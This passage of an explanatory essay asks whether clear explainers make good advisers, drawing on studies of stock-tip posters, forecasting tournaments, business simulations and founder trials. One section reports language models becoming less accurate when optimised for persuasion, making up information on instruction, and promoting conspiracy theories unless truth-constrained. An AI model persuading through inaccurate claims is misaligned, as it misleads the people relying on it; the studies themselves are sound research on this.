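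Many of these people were hardly influencers, since the median user had ten followers. The finding that most have negative skill therefore describes people who post about shares, and is weak evidence about those with large audiences. Following someone is also free, and people may do it for entertainment without trading on the advice. A large audience might even lower an adviser's score, because if followers buy at once, the price may jump on the day of the post and fall back during the 20 days that count toward the score.

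The study doesn't measure clarity either. A clear analysis of a company's accounts and a row of rocket emojis could each count as one positive post.

### Persuasion and accuracy in language models

Audiences also shape explanations when someone writes many versions and keeps the ones that persuade them. Human writers do this over time by noticing which essays succeed, and researchers can do it faster with language models.

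In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then used another language model to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

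In one test, open models drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and a program trained on earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. According to the accepted manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing replies this way increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for falsehoods.

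Facts persuaded people more than stories or moral appeals did. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. But a March 2025 version of GPT-4o got only 62% of its claims right when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The study's averages were 5.6 claims per conversation, with 16% inaccurate.

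People responded to the number of claims, and the models made more mistakes when they supplied more of them. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, too short to check 22 claims. Readers in the forecasting tournaments made a similar mistake when they gave high ratings to long rationales.

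Persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off may also be smaller for human writers, who have reputations to protect and can't produce 20 claims in a few minutes.

Newer AI models show that a speaker's standards can make up for what the audience fails to notice. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models arguing against conspiracy theories were not consistently more persuasive than models arguing for them. People even rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative. Instructions to provide only accurate information sharply reduced the models' power to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. This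 gives readers a reason to care whether a human writer checks claims and publishes corrections, even if other readers don't seem to notice.

### Readers who check arguments

Admirers of an influential writer on a technical danger can reply that the writer's readers are nothing like small investors on StockTwits. Many are specialists who read closely, argue back and catch mistakes, so a writer who satisfies them has passed a test that the most popular StockTwits users never faced.

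Some of the evidence from finance supports this. Kakhbod and colleagues cite estimates that about 94% of professional analysts have skill at predicting returns, compared with 56% of contributors to Seeking Alpha, an investment site that screens them, and fewer than 30% of StockTwits users. But employers and editors chose those analysts and contributors, so the comparison doesn't show that expert readers would choose as well as they did. The estimates also come from different methods, and Kakhbod and colleagues cite another study in which StockTwits users outperformed Seeking Alpha's.

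The accelerators in Hu and Ma's study were professionals too, and they still favored enthusiastic pitches. This is weak evidence that enthusiasm would also sway specialist readers, because a one-minute video contains little for an expert to check. In a long technical essay, a reader who knows the subject can find false premises and missing steps.

Careful readers may still fail to identify good advisers if they never learn who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. One assistant always argued for the right answer and another for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the correct assistant 67% of the time and the incorrect one 21% of the time.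 When they didn't see the correct answers, the incorrect assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the correct one 38% of the time, and Jones and colleagues treat these two as equally persuasive.

The questions were hard for the people answering them. In a trial run, students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Specialists would have recognized many of the bad arguments without help. Their advantage is smaller on questions of strategy, where feedback comes late or never.

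Screening by specialists can help audiences even when it is imperfect. Suppose again that clarity and accuracy are unrelated among the 400 writers on banking crises. Specialists recommend 80% of the accurate writers and 40% of the inaccurate ones, and the public reads only the clear writers on the specialists' list. Two thirds of the writers the public reads are accurate, compared with half if it had chosen by clarity alone.

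That improvement depends on the specialists judging the quality that the public needs. If they can judge only whether a writer has described a danger correctly, and describing dangers well is unrelated to choosing good responses, the share of good strategists among the writers who pass their screening will be the same as before.

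## What a recommendation needs beyond a forecast

When specialists confirm that a writer has described a danger correctly, they have checked a diagnosis, which is an account of what is wrong and why. A prediction adds an estimate of how likely the danger is to do harm. A recommendation proposes an action, and it is good only if that action would turn out better than the alternatives.

Decision theorists usually compare actions by expected value:

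expected value of an action = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome if someone takes the action) × (value of the outcome)

The best action is the one with the highest total value, counting the drawbacks of the action itself. Doing nothing is also an action, and an explanation of a danger mostly helps people estimate the total for doing nothing. It can also help with other actions, because someone who knows how a disaster would happen may see where to interrupt it. Management researchers have tested a version of this idea by asking whether managers with a better mental model (an internal picture of what causes what) make better decisions. But an adviser has to list the options, estimate their effects, value the outcomes, anticipate how other people would respond, and check whether anyone could carry out the plan in time.

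### Two advisers who agree on the danger

Suppose a fungus that kills banana plants is spreading toward a country, and the government consults a botanist and a customs officer. Both say that under present policy the fungus has a 30% chance of destroying the country's crop in the next five years, a loss of $100 million. The government could ban imports of banana plants, or allow them and inspect every shipment. The figures in the table are invented, and costs are in millions of dollars.

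| Adviser | Policy | Chance of losing the crop | Expected crop loss | Cost of the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No change | 30% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Botanist | Ban | 10% | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Botanist | Inspections | 25% | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Customs officer | Ban | 22% | 22 | 15 | 37 |
| Customs officer | Inspections | 20% | 20 | 3 | 23 |

The botanist recommends a ban. The customs officer thinks a ban would be worse than doing nothing, because smugglers would bring in uninspected plants and farmers would run short of new stock. Their forecasts under present policy are identical, so they would get the same Brier score. If the government follows either recommendation, nobody will find out whether the 30% forecast was right.

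The botanist could not change the customs officer's mind by winning only one of their arguments. Even if the officer accepted that a ban would cut the risk to 10%, the ban would still total 25, against 23 for inspections. The officer would also have to accept the botanist's lower estimate of what a ban costs.

The botanist's advice also depends on values and politics. By the botanist's estimates, a ban is the best policy only if losing the crop would cost more than $40 million, and below that figure the government should do nothing. Someone who agreed with every probability but cared less about banana farms could reasonably oppose the ban. If parliament might reject the ban, and the failed attempt would leave no time to set up inspections, the botanist should recommend it only when its chance of passing is above 25%.

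Both advisers may also have missed an option. If farmers could replant with a resistant variety for $6 million and cut the risk to 5%, the total would be $11 million, lower than any total in the table. Forecasting the fungus more accurately would not have helped the advisers think of this option.

An adviser can also recommend well while forecasting badly. If inspections cost $3 million and cut the risk by a third whatever its level, they are better than doing nothing whenever the risk is above 9%. An adviser who estimates the risk at 15% and one who estimates it at 60% should both prefer inspections to doing nothing. In *Forecasts and decisions*, Popper, Lempert and colleagues (2021) distinguish forecasting from helping people decide, and argue that analysts should aim for better decisions when uncertainty makes forecasting hard.

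Disagreements like the one between the botanist and the customs officer occur in foreign policy. *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, a 2021 War on the Rocks essay that Tetlock co-wrote, draws on interviews with 15 experts and the writings of many more. It sorts American views of China into four schools, according to how aggressive and how capable each school thought China was. Within every school, people favored different mixtures of confrontation, competition and cooperation. The differences seemed to depend on whether people cared most about military, economic or environmental questions, whether they thought one country's gain was another's loss, and what jobs they held. Writers who agree that advanced AI is very dangerous have likewise recommended opposite courses.

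### Forecasters on other tests of judgment

The same people might be good at both forecasting and choosing, even if the two tasks are different. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested part of this idea in *How generalizable is good judgment?* They gave two online surveys to superforecasters (the most accurate 2% of participants each year in the government-sponsored tournaments), less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates. The surveys tested whether people reasoned correctly about probability, used words like "likely" with much the same meaning across topics, and clearly separated "almost impossible" from "almost certain".

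Superforecasters came first or tied for first on everything. Two of the tasks called for a decision about a patient:

- In one task, people chose between two medical tests for a patient with one of two diseases. The less informative test was more likely to give a positive result for the likelier disease, which made it tempting. The better test was the choice of 77% of superforecasters, 63% of the other forecasters and 54% of undergraduates.
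- In the other task, the right decision was to skip a test because neither result could change the treatment. The figures were 71%, 63% and 38%.

For these decisions, participants received the options, the probabilities and the goal, and only had to combine them correctly. In the banana example, that would mean calculating the last column of the table from the other figures. Participants did not have to think of a third test or guess how the patient would react to a treatment.

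Across the two surveys, correlations between the different kinds of judgment ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20. Mellers and colleagues then combined each person's results into a single score, which correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other. Correcting for measurement error raised these correlations to 0.73 and 0.84. The team suggested that good judgment may be more unified than researchers had thought.

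The corrected figures estimate what a perfectly reliable test would have found. The size of the correction implies that the actual tests had reliabilities of only about 0.4 and 0.5, where 1 means no measurement error. A reader judging a real adviser has no perfect test either, so the uncorrected figures are a better guide to what they could learn. Some of the difference between superforecasters and the other forecasters may also come from experience, because the superforecasters had worked in teams, while the others had worked alone and received no training in probability.

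Practice at one kind of forecasting may not help much with another. In the 2017 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock said that calibration training on one topic carries over only modestly to others. He advised charity funders, for example, to practice on projects much like those they will judge.

### Analysts who forecast and recommend

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings and recommend which shares to buy, so researchers can score the same people on both. Loh and Mian (2006), in *Do accurate earnings forecasts facilitate superior investment recommendations?*, found that the more accurate forecasters made more profitable recommendations. In a 2003 draft of the paper, they compared each analyst's errors with the average error of the analysts covering the same company. They then measured the share's return while each recommendation stood, minus the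 return on shares in companies of similar size. The recommendations of the most accurate third of analysts earned 10.8% a year more than those of the least accurate third. In a later version, Loh and Mian (2004) reported a gap of 1.27% a month between the top and bottom fifths.

This is the clearest evidence that accurate forecasters can also be good advisers, but share recommendations are an unusually easy case for the claim. The analyst picks from a few ratings, every investor wants a higher return, and a company's earnings hardly depend on what the analyst recommends. An accurate earnings forecast therefore provides most of what the analyst needs to make a recommendation. When an analyst correctly expects higher earnings than others do, a recommendation to buy will often profit as the price jumps on the news, so the scores for forecasts and recommendations partly measure the same insight.

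Investors could not have earned the 10.8% by following the draft's method. Loh and Mian averaged each analyst's accuracy over the same years as the returns, 1994 to 1999, and nobody in 1995 knew which analysts would prove accurate by 1999. The 10.8% is also a difference between group averages, so it doesn't show how often the more accurate of two analysts gave the better advice.

Industry polls also rate analysts on the quality of their written reports, which is the closest thing in this work to clear explanation. Loh and Mian note that people commonly expect the best analysts to write good reports as well as forecast and recommend well, but they left the reports out of their study because writing quality is subjective and hard to test.

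A forecast can improve a recommendation only if the adviser uses it. In *How do analysts use their earnings forecasts in generating stock recommendations?*, Bradshaw (2004) compared analysts' recommendations with share valuations that four models produced from the analysts' own forecasts. Analysts tended to recommend companies they expected to grow quickly over the long term. Expected growth alone is a poor basis for a recommendation, because shares in a fast-growing company are a bad purchase if the price already assumes even faster growth.

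A more recent contest, the M6 competition, scored people on both tasks over twelve months from February 2022. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Announcing the M6 Forecasting Competition* (2022) said that one key measure would be how well entrants turned forecasts into profitable decisions. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2025) examined entrants' forecasts and investments in 100 publicly traded assets, and its abstract describes the connection between the two as "limited". Some entrants may have had good reason to depart from their forecasts, because a contest with prizes can reward a bold gamble more than a sensible investment. Still, if decisions diverge from forecasts when everyone has the same assets and the same goal, they can easily diverge when an adviser also has to invent the options.

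### The path nobody took

The probabilities in the expected value formula are forecasts of what would happen if someone took an action. These are harder to score than ordinary forecasts and easy to confuse with other probabilities. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes three: the chance of an event as things stand, its chance in cases where some condition happens to hold, and its chance if someone makes that condition hold.

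Suppose countries inspect banana plants mostly when the fungus is already close. Outbreaks may then be more common in countries with inspections, even if inspections prevent some of them. A forecaster who uses the outbreak rate in those countries may predict very accurately where the next outbreak will be. But a government that thought inspections caused the higher rate would abandon a policy that works.

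Real events also test only the policy that somebody chose. If the government bans imports, nobody will see what inspections would have done. Suppose it does ban them and the crop survives. The botanist gave this outcome a 90% chance and the customs officer 78%, so both expected it. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right about the ban should now be about 54% confident that the botanist was right.

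With so little evidence, people can believe what suits them. In the 2019 80,000 Hours interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock gives the example of Ronald Reagan and the Soviet Union. Conservatives took it as obvious that the Cold War would have dragged on without Reagan, while liberals took it as obvious that the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway and that he wasted hundreds of billions of dollars on defense. Tetlock compares this to running a medical trial and making up the data for the control group.

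The essay on China partly addressed this by estimating how each school's forecasts would change if history had gone differently. For instance, if the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defenses, the school most worried about China would have put the chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years at 32% instead of 39%. These figures are the researchers' estimates of what experts believe, not the experts' own answers, and they can't show what would really have happened. But they do suggest that people sometimes argue bitterly over past policy choices that, given their own beliefs, made little difference.

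### Rerunning history in a game

Researchers can find out what would have happened under a different choice if they simulate the situation themselves. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which sponsored the earlier forecasting tournaments, tried this in a program described in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. The agency wanted better answers to such what-if questions because organizations use them to draw lessons from failures. According to IARPA, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations.

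Tetlock's team used Civilization V, a strategy game in which players build cities, trade and fight wars. Computer players ran the civilizations. Human participants read a report of how the game had gone, then forecast how it would have gone if something had been different at, say, turn 100. The organizers could make that change and rerun the game from that point.

Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that some people who knew the game very well made poor forecasts, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well by using a few simple statistical rules. This surprised his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, because playing well seems to require knowing what each move will lead to. He suggested that good players may have trained their intuition for the best moves but not for moves they would never seriously consider. If so, people can choose well without being able to forecast the results of the options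 they reject, and their forecasting scores would understate their judgment. Tetlock was describing unfinished research and gave no figures. The 2021 essay in War on the Rocks reported that work on simulated worlds had strengthened the case that top forecasters can be well calibrated, including about alternative histories.

Lee and colleagues built a similar test for language models using Freeciv, a game modeled on the Civilization series. They copied a saved game, gave one civilization 500 extra gold or switched its government to a republic, and let the altered game run on. In one check, Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of about 0.17 on ordinary questions, and rewording them as conditional questions without changing the game made almost no difference. On questions about an actual switch to a republic, it scored 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The demonstration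 was small, but it showed that a model can score well on ordinary forecasts and still score badly on the effects of an action.

Lee and colleagues also propose running the same starting position many times, so that researchers could compare a forecast of 30% with how often the event occurs, rather than with a single outcome that may be due to luck. But the computer opponents in Freeciv follow fixed rules, and policies often fail because people adapt to them, as the smugglers do in the banana example.

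### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments also let us compare the results of several options, because researchers can give different treatments to similar groups. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of one experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers spent ten minutes alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys, and each group had a different reason to try hard, such as payment per point or comparison with other people. The experts saw the results of three treatments and predicted how many points people would score under the other 15.

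The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of even five experts was much more accurate than relying on one. Full professors did no better than assistant professors, and highly cited experts did no better than others, although the experts had expected citations to matter. People who forecast one treatment accurately tended to forecast the rest accurately too, especially among non-experts.

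DellaVigna and Pope also compared the experts with students and online workers. The experts made smaller errors, but they were no better at ranking the treatments by effectiveness. The other groups often misjudged how hard people would work overall, which made all their forecasts too high or too low without changing the ranking.

Someone who has to pick one option needs a correct ranking of the options more than exact forecasts. Suppose one reminder letter would raise enrollment in a program by 20 percentage points and another by 25. An adviser who predicts 23 for the weaker letter and 22 for the stronger one is off by only three points on each, but recommends the wrong letter. Another adviser, who predicts 5 and 10, recommends the right letter despite being off by 15 points on both. That adviser's low forecasts might still lead to the wrong decision about whether to send a letter at all.

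Advisers also have to judge whether what worked in one place will work in another. In *Stability of Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2022) asked experts how far an experiment's findings would change with different participants, tasks and measures of output. The findings held up across demographic groups much better than the experts expected. The assumption that nothing would change predicted the results very well, while the experts' forecasts were "not that informative."

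### Forecasting every option

Someone could object that all of this is still forecasting. According to fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, "every policy and strategy is a claim about how the future will transpire." DellaVigna and Pope likewise point out that an economist who tells a government to reword a letter is guessing that new wording will do more than anything else at the same price. On this view, a good forecaster can simply forecast the result of each option and recommend the best one.

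The objection is right about a large part of the problem. The botanist and the customs officer disagree mainly about what a ban would do and what it would cost, and whoever forecasts these better will probably give better advice. But someone has to suggest resistant plants as an option before anyone can forecast their effects, and a forecast can't determine how much a lost farm matters.

A good record on tournament questions is also only partial evidence that someone can forecast a policy's effects. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that tournaments were at least two-thirds short of a mechanism that could guide policy precisely. Tournament questions must be narrow enough to have definite answers, while the questions that decide a policy debate are usually broad.

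An adviser who picks the option with the best forecast also tends to pick one that was overrated, even if the forecaster's errors average out to zero. Suppose ten policies would work equally well, and the forecaster slightly overrates some and slightly underrates others. The policy that looks best will be one of the overrated ones. The more options an adviser compares, the further the recommended one is likely to fall short of its forecast, and an adviser who ignores this may recommend acting when doing nothing would have been better.

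Forecasting every option works best when people make the same kind of choice many times and learn what each option does, as when a company tests several versions of a letter. It works worst when a country makes a choice only once and rivals adjust their own plans in response.

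## Explanation and decisions in management research

Management scholars have used simulations and trials in real firms to study whether people who understand a business make better decisions about it. In the simulations, many people each run a simulated company, making recurring choices such as what to charge and how much to produce, and researchers compare the results. Most of the findings suggest that understanding a business helps people make better decisions about it. There is much less evidence that people who sound impressive when they discuss a business make better decisions.

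### Running a simulated product launch

*Mental models, decision rules, and performance heterogeneity* (Gary and Wood, 2011) tested whether a more accurate mental model of cause and effect leads to better management. Their earlier conference paper, *Mental Models, Decision Making and Performance in Complex Tasks*, describes the task. Each of 63 MBA students managed a new product for 40 simulated quarters and tried to earn the highest total profit. Half of them set only the price and production capacity, in a market with 19 connected variables. The others also set marketing spending and faced a competitor, in a market with more than 30 connected variables.

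The main difficulty is that sales of a new product can grow quickly and then collapse. Sales accelerate at first because buyers tell other people about the product, then fall once most of the people who want it have it. A manager who expects the early growth to continue will keep adding capacity until there is nobody left to sell to.

After three practice runs, the students answered a questionnaire about the market. Each item named two variables, such as orders and the backlog of unfilled orders. Students had to say whether one affected the other, in which direction the influence ran, and whether the two moved in the same or opposite directions. Each item had nine possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 11%. The researchers had the simulation's equations, so they knew the right answer to every item. Gary and Wood report in *Unpacking Mental Models through Lab Experiments*, their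 slides on this and later experiments, that scores ranged from 32% to 81% and averaged 56%. Their measure also included questions in which students saw a graph of one variable and had to say how another would respond, the kind of new question that best reveals understanding.

The students then ran the product three more times, and 43 of them did so again 15 weeks later. Students whose mental models were one standard deviation more accurate performed 22% to 40% better. For knowledge of only the key principles of how a product spreads through a market, the difference was 17% to 38%. Managers therefore didn't need an accurate picture of the whole business to do well, which is encouraging because explanations always leave something out.

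In the conference paper, scores on the questionnaire correlated with performance 15 weeks later at 0.32, 0.40 and 0.46 in the three runs. A correlation of 0.40 means that if two students are picked at random, the one with the more accurate model is the better manager about 63% of the time. Some of this correlation arises because students with the simpler market both understood and managed it better. But accuracy still predicted performance after Gary and Wood controlled for complexity and for scores on the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools.

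The GMAT results also bear on whether general intelligence makes the same people good at explaining and at choosing. GMAT scores correlated with the accuracy of students' mental models (0.35) but hardly at all with their performance on the same day (0.08). In this task, intelligence seems to have helped students mainly in learning how the market worked. But MBA students have all done fairly well on the GMAT, so the test may be less informative about them than about a broader group.

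Gary and Wood found that the students' mental models missed some real influences (blind spots) and included others that didn't exist ("superstitious" beliefs). Students with more accurate models also came closer to weighting each piece of information correctly when they set prices and capacity. But the weights students used had stopped changing by the fourth run, so those with bad decision rules did not correct them with more practice.

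### Giving people a correct explanation

Students answered the questionnaire after the practice runs, so those who happened to manage well early on might have seen more of how the market behaved and learned more from it. In another experiment, Gary and Wood dealt with this problem by randomly assigning 69 graduate students to run a different simulated company with or without a map explaining its main causes and effects. One version of the map also showed how long each effect took.

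Students with either map understood the causes better, scoring 65% and 67%, compared with 56% for those without one. Gary and Wood report that the groups with maps earned average profits of $249 million and $244 million, compared with $134 million for the group without.

This is strong evidence that a correct explanation can improve the decisions of the people who receive it. It doesn't show that someone who draws a good map would run the company well, which a reader would need to know before taking the mapmaker's advice. The researchers also knew how the simulation worked, so their map was certain to be correct. Students who received an equally clear but wrong map might have done worse than those who received no map.

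People may also fail to apply what they have learned when a new setting looks different. Gary and Wood had 96 university students manage a simulated production team and then a cricket team with the same underlying structure. Only 42% noticed that the two were alike. Students who had practiced under more varied conditions were more likely to notice this and did better with the cricket team. An adviser who understands one kind of crisis could fail to recognize it in another industry, or mistake a different problem for it.

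### Founders who state and test a theory

Unlike simulations, real businesses don't have known rules. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines four randomized trials covering 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. These include the 116 startups from the first trial, published in 2020 as *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*.

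All the founders learned the same tools, including a one-page chart of a business model, customer interviews, surveys and experiments. Half could use them however they liked. The others were taught to use them as a scientist would, by stating a theory of why customers would value their product, deriving predictions that could turn out wrong, testing the predictions and revising the theory. Every instructor taught both kinds of class, so differences between teachers could not explain the results.

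One founder in London sold consumer electronics. His theory was that most customers don't understand technology and only want to solve a particular problem, so a shop should advertise solutions and hide the technical details. To test it, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and others simply as products. The cards he advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

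Founders with the scientific training were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project during the study. Overall, 34% of firms abandoned theirs. The trained founders were more likely to make exactly one major change of direction, and less likely to make more than two. By the end, their firms had earned about €7,000 more on average than the others.

Camuffo and colleagues regard the extra terminations as a benefit, because abandoning a bad idea frees the founder to do something better. That is plausible, but nobody can know how the abandoned projects would have turned out, and a founder who has learned to doubt everything might also give up on a good idea.

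The result for revenue is less certain. Many firms earned nothing, while the most successful one earned almost €1.5 million, enough to raise the average of a group of 380 firms by nearly €4,000. The difference in revenue favored the scientific training in all four trials. It was statistically significant when the trials were combined (p = 0.03), but in only one trial on its own.

Research assistants also interviewed the founders regularly and rated how much they used theories and tests to make decisions. Across all 759 firms, the correlation between a founder's average rating and revenue was only 0.11. The interviewers rated how founders reasoned, not how clearly they spoke, but this is one of the few cases in which researchers compared what people said about their decisions with how their businesses did. The training could well be useful even though a listener could learn little about a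 firm's revenue from hearing its founder reason.

The scientific training in the four trials taught founders both to state a theory and to test it, so the trials can't show which part helped. *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that separated the two, with 151 agricultural entrepreneurs in Tanzania. Both groups learned to test their ideas on customers, but only one group first learned to work out a theory of cause and effect. Suppose an entrepreneur wants to sell bottled gas to city households that cook with charcoal. With only the training in testing, they would check separate assumptions, such as whether households know that charcoal smoke is bad for them. With the training in theory as well, they would first set out how the assumptions fit together, then test the links between them.

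The theory group earned higher revenue and profit, and the two groups abandoned their projects at similar rates. This suggests that testing explains much of the extra termination in the European trials, and that stating a theory has a separate benefit. Agarwal and colleagues think theory helped because founders who had one changed several parts of the business together, instead of changing one part without adjusting the others to fit.

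*When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?*, which apparently analyzes the same London trial, found that founders with well-developed businesses used the training to fine-tune their strategy, while those at an earlier stage questioned the core of theirs. The more developed businesses benefited more in the short run, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab.

A theory might help even someone who has the causes wrong. In *Occam's Razor is a Theory*, Singell compared two kinds of simulated decision-makers, each with ten connected choices to make and 100 rounds in which to improve. One kind treated some of the choices as a bundle and looked for the combination that had worked best. The other put the same choices in a causal order, settled the first, and then chose each of the rest in light of the earlier ones. The second kind found better strategies, even though Singell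 had picked the causal order at random. The order made it easier to work out which choice had caused a bad result.

If real founders benefit in the same way, a theory helps partly by making feedback easier to learn from, so the theory's success is weaker evidence that the founder understood the business. The simulated decision-makers also gained this advantage only after many rounds of feedback, which a one-time decision doesn't provide.

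### Running a factory without being able to explain it

The best-known evidence that explaining and deciding are separate skills comes from psychology. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they chose how many workers to employ, and they tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. They did not know the rule behind the simulation:

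output = 2 × workforce − previous output + random error

Here output is in thousands of tons, the workforce is in hundreds, and the error is −1, 0 or 1. If the error stays at 0, a factory that made 6,000 tons last turn will make 8,000 with 700 workers. If the manager then keeps the workforce at 700, output drops back to 6,000, then returns to 8,000. Most people expect a steady workforce to produce steady output, so the factory seems to behave erratically.

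Practice made people better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control of the factory only when they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. On this evidence, someone could be good at explaining the factory or at running it without being good at both.

Later research narrowed this conclusion. Axel Buchner, Joachim Funke and Berry herself argued in 1995 that good managers may have answered questions badly because they had seen the factory in fewer situations. Someone who quickly reaches 9,000 tons and stays there never learns what happens at 3,000, while someone who struggles sees many output levels. The same year, Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found that people seemed to control the sugar factory largely by remembering what had worked in particular situations,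 so they may have had little general knowledge to put into words.

William Stanley and colleagues came closer to testing explanation itself in *Insight without Awareness* (1989), where they asked people practicing this kind of task to explain it to someone else. With enough practice, people could give instructions that helped a newcomer, but their own control of the task had improved well before then.

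The sugar factory studies apply only partly to strategy. A person can run the factory from memory because the same situations keep coming back. Nobody gets hundreds of turns at responding to a new technology, so there are probably few strategists who have learned to choose well through practice alone and can't explain their choices. But someone can learn to answer questions about a problem and still be unable to manage it. This requires no practice, so it is just as possible in strategy as in the sugar factory.

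Business training gives a more practical example of knowledge that doesn't lead to action. *Training Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with more than 4,500 clients of a lender in Peru. Weekly lessons improved some measures of business knowledge and practice but had no significant effect on revenue. Across many trials, standard courses raise sales by about 5% and profits by about 11% on average, but most single trials are too small to detect effects that small. A typical course covers 20 or 30 business practices, and participants improve only one or two.

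Some trainers have tried teaching business owners rules of thumb with much less explanation. Instead of teaching accounting, for example, they tell owners to keep household and business money in separate drawers and to write an IOU whenever they move money between them. In Ecuador, four hours of this training raised daily profits by about 8%. McKenzie and colleagues report that later tests, in countries including India, the Philippines and Ethiopia, mostly found little effect, so simple rules are not a reliable substitute for understanding either.

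### Smart talk and business plans

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton (1999) argued in *The Smart-Talk Trap*, a Harvard Business Review article, that many companies reward people for sounding intelligent rather than for getting things done. They describe "smart talk" as confident, articulate and often containing good ideas, but say it also tends to be needlessly complicated and to dwell on what is wrong with other people's proposals. Managers can hear a clever remark immediately, while a project's results may take years to appear, so good talkers get promoted first.

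Pfeffer and Sutton's evidence consists mainly of cases from companies they studied. They did not compare how well a sample of managers talked with how well they managed, so the article can't show how common the problem is. Part of their argument has experimental support. The psychologist Teresa Amabile (1983) found that readers judged the writers of negative book reviews to be more intelligent and expert, but less likable, than the writers of positive ones. A writer who mainly describes dangers and attacks other people's plans may also seem more intelligent and expert.

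Their complaint applies only partly to clear explanation. They recommend plain language and simple ideas, and they want managers to ask how a company would carry out a plan as well as why it should. Someone can explain a plan in plain language and still be unable to say how the company would carry it out.

The smart-talk argument lacks measurements, which David McKenzie and Dario Sansone provide in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (2019). They studied a national business plan competition in Nigeria that awarded large grants. Judges' scores for the written plans had no correlation with the businesses' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later.

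A business plan explains what a founder intends to do and why it should work, so this result may be evidence against relying on good explanations. But McKenzie and Sansone also tried to predict the same outcomes from facts about the founders, such as their age, gender, ability and industry. These facts had some predictive power, though not much, and machine learning did not noticeably improve on simple models. If hardly anything predicts which small businesses will do well, the judges failed partly because their task was hard. The founders had also come through an earlier round of selection, which would have removed many of the worst applicants and made the rest harder to tell apart.

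Judges score a plan on more than clarity, and a founder may have had help writing it. The study therefore measures how well expert readers' overall opinion of a written plan predicts results. Readers of any strategic proposal have little more than this kind of opinion to rely on.

### Predicting which ventures will succeed

Management scholars use the term strategic foresight for the ability to predict important and uncertain business outcomes. Csaszar and Laureiro-Martínez (2018) introduced a method for studying it that others have since adopted. Participants see two real startups, list the pros and cons of each, and pick the one they expect to succeed. Researchers can then compare the reasons participants gave with whether they picked correctly.

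Heshmati and Csaszar (2023) used this method with MBA students. Students who considered more kinds of factors predicted more accurately, and a strategy course improved both the range of factors they considered and their predictions. Before the course, they focused mostly on whether customers would like the product and neglected less visible factors such as competition within the industry. Kapoor and Wilde (2023) found that people who revised their beliefs in response to new information had better foresight, especially when their revisions followed Bayes' theorem. Both results agree with research on forecasting tournaments and political experts, where good forecasters considered more and changed their minds more readily.

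A newer experiment did not find the same benefits from breadth or from a strategy course. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (2026), 348 people with experience of business strategy watched crowdfunding videos for a water filter bottle and for a device that charges and stores things at a power socket. The bottle company had raised its money, delivered on time and later sold through other shops, while the device company had failed at all three. About 61% correctly picked the bottle. Picking correctly had a correlation of 0.07 with the number of kinds of factors a person listed and 0.02 with having taken a strategy course.

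The researchers also gave some participants a chatbot. Its users listed more kinds of factors but were not significantly better at picking the successful company. This is consistent with people borrowing broad reasons without the judgment that usually goes with them. However, everyone judged the same pair of companies, and one right or wrong answer is very little evidence of a person's skill, so the negative result is too weak to overturn the earlier ones.

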